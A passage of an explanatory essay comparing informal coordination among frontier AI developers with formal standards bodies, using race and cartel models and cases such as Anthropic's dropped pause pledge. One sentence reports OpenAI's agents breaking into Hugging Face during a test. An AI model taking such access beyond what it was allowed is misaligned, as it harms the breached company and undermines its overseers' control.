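# Informal coordination among a few AI developers compared with formal standards bodies

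## Two ways for AI developers to coordinate

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. There are few such companies because a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing power and money, as well as engineers who are hard to hire. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. China also has capable developers. The group changes as the technology advances. On its *Our mission* page, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded in 2023, counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A company can therefore trail the leader by some months and still qualify. The Forum made the test generous to include more of the companies that could contribute to its work.

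AI developers compete for customers, staff and investors. They also share some dangers, because an accident at one company can hurt people who never dealt with it and lead regulators to crack down on all the others. Developers can agree on safety privately, in small groups that make up their own rules as they go, or work through organisations with open membership and set procedures.

### What there is to agree on

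Facts about threats are the easiest information for developers to share. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page gives as examples the people who may be planning an attack, the technical routes they might use, and signs that a model can help with biological weapons or hacking. Developers can also agree on test methods, so that others can compare two companies' results for the same dangerous ability.

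Setting conditions for release is a bigger step. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that an outside body should test the most powerful models before their public release. The largest step is a pacing agreement, in which developers commit to slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of that month, records public support from the heads of several rival companies. A company that shares a warning about a hacker risks little beyond some embarrassment, but one that slows down may lose revenue and fall behind its competitors. An arrangement that works well for sharing warnings may therefore be useless for slowing development.

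### The forms, and four features people run together

*Informal coordination* is agreement or joint action among a few parties without open membership, published procedure or legal force. A *consortium* is an organisation that companies set up, with its own rules on who may join and what it publishes. A *self-regulatory organisation* is run or funded by an industry, sets rules for its members and may punish those who break them. A *formal standards body*, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adopts technical rules by a published procedure open to all qualifying participants.

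ISO and the IEC, its sister organisation for electrical technology, reserve the word "standard" for a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Some scholars use the word more widely, to include rules written by business consortia if those rules have an effect across borders. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* uses the narrow sense, which is more useful for a comparison because the wide sense puts a consortium and ISO in the same category.

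These definitions involve four separate features: how many members there are, how open the arrangement is, whether it follows a fixed procedure, and whether it binds anyone. The features can vary independently, though people often assume that an informal arrangement is also small and secret. On 2 December 2026, for example, eight companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) published OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, urging organisations to adopt new encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. This arrangement was public and not especially small, but it followed no fixed procedure and bound no one. According to a Reuters report, The Standard's *'Do not ignore this'*, some versions of the text listed SpaceX as a signatory and others did not. A body with a membership roll would probably have avoided this confusion.

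Openness covers both who may join and who may see the work. The encryption statement was public, but the reasons for its urgency were not. Cloudflare's chief executive said he had been briefed and could not yet give all the details. Formal bodies also keep some of their work from public view. Anyone can look up the scope of the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, but ISO requires a user account to see the committee's working documents. Roberts and Ziosi found so little public information on who proposes and drafts standards that they interviewed 50 experts to learn how the process works.

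The table compares four examples on the four features. The "FINRA-style body" is Hassabis's proposal, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers.

| Example | Members | Openness | Fixed procedure | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private call between chief executives | Two or three people | Closed, with no public record | None | The callers' word |
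| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies in mid-2025 | Companies that meet published criteria | A director, and a board of members' representatives | Conditions of membership |
| FINRA-style body | Not settled; developers of the most powerful models | Industry money, government oversight, independent experts on the staff | Tests before release | Voluntary at first, perhaps a condition of market access later |
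| ISO/IEC committee on AI | 45 participating countries and 25 observers | National delegations, with outside organisations in liaison | Published rules, consensus, one country one vote | None alone; laws and contracts can add it |

The rows do not form a single scale from loose to strict, because a body's size and procedure do not determine how binding its standards are. The ISO/IEC committee has by far the most members and the most settled procedure, but its standards bind nobody until a law or contract refers to them. A FINRA-style body might cover only a handful of companies and be able to keep their products off the market. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Hassabis's version as starting with voluntary reviews that could later become compulsory, so one organisation could change its binding force without changing its members. Government oversight is also a separate design choice. The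 Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that the three companies planned to found a standards body without government oversight.

The Frontier Model Forum is harder to classify. According to its *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must publish guidelines for managing serious risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and fund the Forum's work for at least three years. These are substantive entry conditions, but they don't specify which models a company should hold back.

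### Influence and outcome

Coordination can succeed by gaining influence or by changing outcomes, and people can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. *Influence* is the extent to which others adopt a group's text, method or position. An *outcome* is a change in what companies do, or in the resulting harm, compared with what would have happened without the coordination.

Suppose a bank reads the eight companies' encryption statement and moves to the new algorithms two years early. The companies have had influence, but whether they produced an outcome depends on what the bank would have done without the statement, and the US National Security Agency gave much the same advice on the same day. The signatories' own conduct is also hard to interpret. In a second statement three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they were bringing their own move forward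 from several years away to the first half of 2027. But each company had separately found weaknesses in existing encryption while testing unreleased models, and each had enough reason to hurry without the other.

### Five criteria

*Speed* here means the time between someone raising a problem and the parties agreeing on a text or acting together. The eight companies published on the day of the government's announcement, while an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months.

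How quickly companies reach an agreement doesn't show its *depth*, which is how far it requires members to go beyond what each would have done anyway. The eight-company statement is two sentences long, and its only promise is that the signatories are working to help others make the change. A deeper agreement came out of the White House the next day. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies that had signed a voluntary AI accord with the Trump administration (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the month. The depth of this commitment varies by signatory. Anthropic had already promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026),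 so it may have had less to change than a company starting from nothing. Judging depth always involves guessing what a company would have done alone, and that guess warrants some suspicion when it comes from the company itself.

*Coverage* is the share of relevant developers that an agreement reaches. Which developers are relevant depends on the agreement's subject. Cloudflare, for example, matters a great deal to a change in internet encryption but hardly at all to a pacing agreement. An *outsider* is a capable developer that is outside an agreement and can gain from others' restraint. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both the White House accord and the Frontier Model Forum, based on the Forum's mid-2025 membership. Amazon and Microsoft are only in the Forum, and SpaceX and Nvidia are only in the accord. All eight companies are American.

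*Compliance* is the extent to which the parties do what they agreed to do, whether or not anyone can tell. Under the White House accord, a committee of each company's own board is to review that company's compliance, with a first meeting planned by 31 January 2027. Formal standards have a different weakness, because there is no public record of which organisations follow which standard. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed thought few organisations followed AI standards, with exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI inside an organisation.

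*Accountability* is the ability of people outside the group to find out what it agreed, object, and get an answer. Publishing an agreement provides only the first of these. On 4 December 2026, King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace before executives from several frontier developers. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a line saying that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Anyone can read that line, but the principles are not intended to shape future regulation, so a person who suffers such a harm gains no new place to take a complaint.

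### The case for each form

People who favour small private groups say these groups are fast, expert and candid. The claim about speed is the easiest to accept, given ISO's timetable and how quickly AI models change. The claim about expertise is also plausible, since the companies that train the newest models hold much of the knowledge about how they behave. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told CNN that Congress is "obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier", according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. He added that the companies had no consensus on what the rules should be, which limits what their expertise can achieve.

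One argument for informal coordination is that people will admit more when attackers, journalists and customers are not listening. The encryption weaknesses are a very strong example. If either company had shared its discovery with a committee of 45 countries, it might have revealed the method to the people it was trying to stop. Both companies instead consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

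The objection is that the same privacy lets the companies serve their own interests. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He sees the dispute as being about who writes the rules and who gets to take part. Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, but he could still be right, because large companies already have the lawyers and security teams that a complicated certification process requires, and a small rival may not.

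Supporters of formal bodies say they are legitimate, broad and durable. The interviewees in Roberts and Ziosi credited them with strong reputations, robust procedures and wide international representation. Their durability comes partly from the institutions around them. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, and the EU is having European standards written, many derived from ISO/IEC texts, that companies can use to show that they comply with its AI Act. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, similarly argued that existing institutions can spread and enforce standards globally once somebody has written them. A private understanding has no such support and may not outlast the people who reached it. For example, Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August 2026, the month after he made his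 proposal.

Incentives provide another argument for formal bodies. A standard for plugs or file formats needs little enforcement, because a company that ignores it sells products that don't work with others. A safety standard, however, mostly protects people outside the company. Roberts and Ziosi infer that companies left alone have weaker reasons to write demanding safety standards, and that bodies with ties to governments and certification schemes can supply some of the missing pressure.

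Broad participation in formal standards bodies is worth less, though, if leading AI developers stay away. The Future of Humanity Institute complained that they were "notably absent" from standards work, and years later Roberts and Ziosi heard the same about OpenAI. ISO standards are also voluntary, not law, so they would not meet Senator Bernie Sanders's call for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", although he was criticizing the companies' plans.

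Some people would use both forms in sequence. Roberts and Ziosi want formal bodies to handle well-understood problems and leave the newest technical questions to consortia and government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a plan to first work out good practice with developers that could later inform formal standards. This arrangement makes sense for test methods. It is much less clear where a pacing agreement would fit, since the obstacle is each company's fear of what the others will do while it waits, more than the lack of a technical specification.

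## How commercial rivalry works against safety agreements

Companies that fear what competitors will do while they wait may all rush, even if each would prefer that everyone waited. Whether this happens depends on what each company stands to gain or lose, which is easiest to see with made-up numbers.

### Delay or ship

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each nearly finished a new model. Each can ship it now or delay for three months of safety work, and neither knows what the other will choose. If both delay, each earns 10 units of profit. If only one ships now, it takes 4 units from the other. Each hasty release also creates a risk of accidents. On average, this costs the company that ships early 1 unit in lawsuits and lost customers, and costs each company a further 1 unit because an accident makes the public and regulators distrust the whole industry.

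If Alder ships while Birch delays, Alder earns 12 (10 plus 4, minus 1, minus 1) and Birch earns 5 (10 minus 4, minus 1). If both ship, neither has a lead and each earns 7.

If Birch delays, Alder earns 12 units by shipping and 10 by delaying. If Birch ships, Alder earns 7 by shipping and 5 by delaying. Shipping is better either way, and Birch faces the same payoffs, so both ship and earn 7 each when they could have earned 10 each by delaying. Exchanging promises to delay doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each company gains 2 units by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

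Now suppose customers, recruits and courts judge a company partly by what its competitor did, so shipping while the competitor waits lowers its payoff by 3 more units, to 9. Each company now prefers to delay if the other delays (10 against 9) but still prefers to ship if the other ships (7 against 5). This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. The companies can settle on either both delaying or both shipping, depending on what each expects of the other. With these numbers, Alder should delay only if it thinks Birch is more than two-thirds likely to delay as well.

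### What moves companies between the two games

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, put this reasoning into a general form. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Let p be the chance, in Alder's estimate, that Birch will delay. Let a be Alder's payoff if both delay, b if it delays alone, c if it ships alone and d if both ship. Delay pays when

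p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Each of the paper's five factors changes one of these variables. Trust raises p. A larger shared benefit from caution raises a, and better protection for a company that is cautious alone raises b. A smaller reward for exploiting a cautious rival lowers c, and a worse result when everybody rushes lowers d.

Trust is on the list, but no amount of it solves the prisoner's dilemma above, because shipping earns 2 units more at every value of p. Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. This matters for informal coordination because a private meeting between chief executives can raise trust but doesn't change liability law.

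The table changes one fact at a time and keeps everything else in the original example.

| Change | Both delay | Ship alone | Delay alone | Both ship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 5 | 7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Reputation: shipping while the rival waits costs 3 more | 10 | 9 | 5 | 7 | Assurance game; delay needs over 67% confidence |
| Shared accident risk: the first hasty release costs both companies 4, and a second adds nothing | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 | Assurance game; delay needs over 75% confidence |
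| Liability: any hasty release costs its maker 4 instead of 1 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | Delay is better whatever the rival does |

Strong liability does the most to encourage caution, because a company no longer has to guess what its rival will do. Shared accident risk gives both companies a reason to want joint caution, but a company that waits alone loses its market position and then still suffers from an accident it tried to avoid.

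Askell and colleagues argued that liability and regulation usually keep drug companies from racing to the bottom on safety, even though those companies also gain from reaching the market early. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm could fall on people who aren't customers. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so it may bear far less of the loss from a catastrophe than everyone else does.

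The value of a lead matters just as much. If a lead were worth 1 unit instead of 4, and the other original numbers stayed the same, both companies would delay. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants to a market sometimes do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and wait for clearer regulation. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

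They also admit that real companies don't face a clean choice between two options. A developer can invest slightly too little in safety without intending to, and its competitors may be unable to tell. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly also have some extra reasons to cooperate. Some failures to cooperate are good for the public. A price war, for example, has the same structure as the first game, and customers benefit from it.

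### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race to build the first true AI, which they assume will be extremely powerful. Any number of teams can compete, and each can choose any level of safety from none to complete.

Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner succeeds with probability equal to its own safety level s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

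Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The remaining variable, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, teams tend to differ so much in skill that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

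Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Every team then picks the same s and has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of watching another team win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which gives

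s = µ / (e × n),

with a ceiling of 1. More teams mean less safety, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins. More enmity has the same effect.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks to catch up and the strong ones feel less need to. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The leader is then only as careful as its lead allows. Setting µ at 2 in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

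| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability, is usually safer than public knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer when skill differences and enmity are both small. Adding teams usually raises the risk. However, if µ is 4, e is 0.5 and knowledge is private, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak enough to take risks with safety.

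These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, most obviously that the race has a finish line. Askell and colleagues call the case for a definite endpoint speculative and suggest that AI companies may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. This weakens the model's conclusions but doesn't reverse them, because a company with a close competitor still has a reason to hurry.

The score c − s also assumes that every bit of safety slows a team down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that safety can help a company compete. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". In the model's terms, safety would then raise c as well as s. But his evidence is a chief executive's anecdote about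 his own company, and he accepts that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example draws others into both races, which is a bad trade if the "top" is still not safe enough.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that all teams have the same fixed enmity towards each other, but companies can change theirs. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level general AI first. Keeping that promise would reduce e, the model's measure of enmity, towards zero for that project. Enmity can also differ by rival. Amodei wants American companies to slow down together but rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. An agreement that lowers enmity among a few friendly companies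 does not lower their enmity towards a rival they all fear.

The model also leaves out laws, customers and negotiation. Armstrong and colleagues say that agreements could move teams away from the equilibrium, and warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Askell and colleagues see transparency as a source of trust. The two papers conflict less than they appear to because they concern different information. A developer that tells a rival how capable its next model is may encourage the rival to skimp on safety, while a developer that shows it is doing the safety work gives the rival a reason to do the same.

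### Safety rules that hurt competitors

A company may also support a safety agreement because it hurts competitors more than it hurts the company, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Suppose every developer must spend $50 million a year on outside tests. A company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a company with $500 million spends 10% and may have to leave the market. The larger company could then recover the cost of its own tests by winning its rival's former customers. This is the reasoning behind Aidan Gomez's complaint about a "cartel". The tests could still be worth having, and we can infer little about a large company's motives from its support for them.

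One remedy is to exempt small developers. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that whoever decides which developers must justify their safety should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work. But an exemption needs a threshold, and a developer could propose one that favors itself, such as a limit that its own models easily meet or a measure that leaves out its own strengths.

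On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, favour a measure based on perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, describes serious problems with this measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

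A developer that gets much of its progress from reasoning techniques could therefore stay under a perplexity threshold with a model that is more capable than one would expect from its perplexity. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the measure for this reason. It says it published its figures despite their competitive sensitivity and that standards should accommodate different technical approaches, but a measure that only its author can check is still a poor basis for an agreement between rivals.

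### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards at each higher level of model capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, in which the company said its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this commitment.

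Anthropic's main reason for giving up the pledge closely follows the logic of the prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the total risk depends on what several developers do, so if one pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the company that paused will lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected this situation, which it concedes "has not yet arisen".

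In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but this didn't settle the question. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time it finished. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, which describes the highest security level as "currently not possible" and likely to need government help.

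Press coverage put more weight on competition. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This explanation is only partly convincing, because a company with no competitors would still have struggled to interpret the biology tests or keep out the best government hackers.

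Anthropic replaced the pledge with two lists. One sets out what it plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix adds three promises that depend on rivals:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
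- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first promise matches the position of the leader in the race model, who can be careful while its lead lasts. The second fits an assurance game, but it includes the word "every", so a single reckless outsider is enough to stop it from applying. None of the three commits Anthropic to a delay in a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure to cut corners is strongest. Anthropic adds that it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in. Version 3.4, which Anthropic published in July 2026, still lists the appendix.

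In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. This criticism has some force even for those who accept Anthropic's reasons. Competitors who believed the old pledge could be fairly confident that Anthropic wouldn't exploit their caution beyond a certain point. The new policy gives them much less assurance of that.

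Anthropic credits its old policy with some success inside and outside the company, including stronger internal safeguards. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is evidence that the policy influenced them, but it is harder to know whether either company would have written a framework anyway.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

In April 2025, OpenAI made its safeguards partly dependent on what other companies do. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires it to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area before deploying it. For a model that reaches the "Critical" level, this requirement starts during development. The April update added that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

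Under the clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

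There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere, one company's refusal to offer it may protect nobody. The public acknowledgement also stops OpenAI from quietly lowering its requirements. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival has behaved badly enough to trigger the clause and how much extra risk counts as meaningful. If several companies adopted similar clauses, one careless release could allow all of them to relax their requirements at once.

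The clause may not last in this form. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the framework after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. That is a substantial disadvantage if competitors don't add similar monitoring.

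### Companies that delayed anyway

Around the time Anthropic dropped its pledge, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor. Before the end of 2026, each of two companies had slowed down on its own, at least briefly.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which Altman and Brockman said came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when it had new shareholders to satisfy. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. It is using the extra six weeks to move technical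 staff to safety work and set up computers that better protect its models from theft.

Under the simple prisoner's dilemma, neither company would have delayed. OpenAI's case fits the liability row of the earlier table quite well. InfoCom reports that TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents, and a company that fears its own next accident has a reason to wait whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, since Amodei says no security or safety risk prompted it. Reputation or sincere concern about the danger may have played a part. Both companies describe their delays as costly, but outsiders have no independent evidence of how costly.

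Altman and Brockman also complain that they increasingly make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In a prisoner's dilemma, this knowledge would make no difference, because a company does better by shipping whatever its competitors do. If it would change what OpenAI does, the company's situation is closer to an assurance game, and reliable information about its competitors could be very valuable.

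## How the number of participants changes what can be agreed

Alder and Birch, the two companies in the earlier example, each had one competitor to watch. With ten developers, each has to watch nine, any of which could break the agreement. Small groups should therefore find it easier to cooperate, and experiments with simulated markets support this. However, part of the reasoning doesn't apply to safety, and a small group leaves capable developers outside the agreement.

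### Olson on shared goods

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic case for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Shared goods benefit all members of a group, including those who didn't help pay for them, so everyone would like someone else to pay. Olson thought this problem gets worse as a group grows, because each member receives a smaller share of the benefit and larger groups cost more to organise.

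Suppose a set of tests for dangerous hacking abilities costs $10 million to build and saves developers $60 million in total. Three equal developers would save $20 million each, so any one would gain by building the tests alone. Ten equal developers would save only $6 million each, so none would pay the full cost, although any two could split it and each gain $1 million.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a shared good to pay its full cost alone. A big group can be privileged if its members benefit unequally. If one of the ten developers received 40% of the savings, it would save $24 million and would build the tests even if no other developer contributed. The other nine would get them free, which Olson described as exploitation of the great by the small.

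The assumption of a fixed $60 million total is the weak point when this argument is applied to safety. Ten companies that share a market each get less than three would, but a safety test remains just as useful to one company when others use it too. If the tests save every developer $20 million however many developers there are, a company in a group of ten has as much to gain from them as a company in a group of three. The company in the larger group may still hold back in the hope that one of the other nine will pay.

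### How patient companies have to be

Companies that deal with each other for years can also punish a member that stops cooperating. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) describes the standard calculation for cartels, groups of companies that agree to limit competition so they can charge more.

Suppose n firms with equal costs sell the same product. While they all keep to the agreed price, they split the monopoly profit Π equally, so each earns Π/n per period. A firm that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost all of Π for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, so no firm makes a profit again.

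What a firm does depends on its discount factor δ, the present value of a dollar it will receive next period. At δ = 0.9, next period's dollar is worth 90 cents today. Cooperating forever is worth

Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + ...) = Π / (n(1 − δ)),

while cheating is worth Π. Cooperation holds only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which gives

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The table also shows the highest return per period that a firm can demand on its money and still prefer to cooperate, and the number of pairs in the group, n(n − 1)/2.

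| Firms | Each firm's share | Lowest discount factor | Highest required return | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 100% | 1 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 50% | 3 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.80 | 25% | 10 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 11% | 45 |

Larger groups need more patient members because each firm's share of the profit shrinks while the reward for cheating stays the same. They also have more relationships to maintain. If every company has to reach its own understanding with every other, three companies need 3 relationships and ten need 45. With a central office, ten companies need only ten, one for each member. Levenstein and Suslow found many successful cartels in industries with many firms, but these almost always relied on an industry association.

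A "period" in this calculation is the time it takes the others to notice cheating and respond, so faster monitoring can make up for having more participants. If developers see a 40% chance each year that their rivalry will end for good, perhaps because a government takes over or one company gets too far ahead to catch, a benefit due in a year is worth 60% of the same benefit now, ignoring interest. If they need a year to discover a breach, two of them can cooperate but three can't. If they need only three months, the discount factor per period rises to about 0.88, and as many as eight can cooperate.

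This part of the theory applies fairly well to safety agreements, but the 1 − 1/n threshold doesn't, because it comes from dividing a fixed profit. If Alder and Birch play their game repeatedly, each earns 10 a round by delaying, or 12 once and 7 from then on by breaking the agreement. Delay holds if δ is at least (12 − 10)/(12 − 7), or 0.4. Now suppose there are more companies, and each hasty release still lowers its maker's payoff by 1 unit and every company's by a further 1. If a company that ships alone takes 4 units from each competitor, the threshold rises to 0.6 with three companies and 0.7 with five. If it takes 4 units from all of them together, the threshold falls to 0.33 with three and 0.25 with five. Cooperation is easier in a larger group in that case, because each company loses more when they all rush.

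Punishment is also a bigger problem in safety than in pricing. Unlike a price war, a race to punish a developer for breaking a pacing agreement endangers the public as well as the companies doing the punishing. A developer may reasonably doubt that its competitors would respond to a violation by racing. They could use a milder penalty, such as cutting the offender off from shared tests and warnings, but this would deter less.

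### Markets in the laboratory, and real cartels

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, tested the effect of group size in an experiment. Participants acted as firms in markets of two, three, four or five, and repeatedly chose how much to produce. The more they produced in total, the lower the price, so they could all earn more if they all produced less. Participants in some two-firm markets did this. Three-firm markets tended to produce about what theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, and markets with four or five firms produced that much or more.

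Longer experience doesn't seem to lead larger markets to lasting cooperation. An earlier study found that markets slowly became more cooperative over 1,200 periods. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran a similar experiment for the same number of periods. Their two-firm markets also slowly became more cooperative, but none of their four-firm markets settled into permanent cooperation.

These results give reason to doubt that four or five developers count as a small group. But the participants had to cooperate without talking to each other, whereas executives can talk. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews later studies that also found more cooperation in smaller markets, including two that found this specifically when participants could not communicate.

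Members of real cartels talk to each other, and many cartels last. In Levenstein and Suslow's survey, the average duration is about five years, but many cartels collapse within a year, many others last between five and ten years, and a few survive for decades. The samples aren't random, because cartels are often secret and some of the data cover only those that prosecutors caught.

Cheating is less of a threat to cartels than the theory implies. Cartels most often failed because new competitors entered or members disagreed about how to adjust the deal when conditions changed. Successful cartels invested in monitoring, through joint sales agencies or regular reports to each other, and often left routine checks to lower-level managers while executives decided policy. In industries that formed cartels repeatedly, the later ones lasted longer. But the danger from new competitors grew over time,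 because outsiders had longer to respond to the high prices.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011), a later study of modern international cartels, separated cartels that competition authorities broke up from those that ended for other reasons, such as defection, disagreement or the entry of new competitors. Cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were significantly less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to end without intervention by the authorities. The paper concludes that "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Retaliation may be partly a symptom, since a cartel that is already failing has more cheats to punish.

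For AI developers, this suggests putting less effort into penalties and more into deciding in advance what happens if circumstances change. A pacing agreement could specify, for example, what members may do if one of them makes a breakthrough or an outsider catches up, so that they don't have to negotiate this when they trust each other least.

### When larger groups do better

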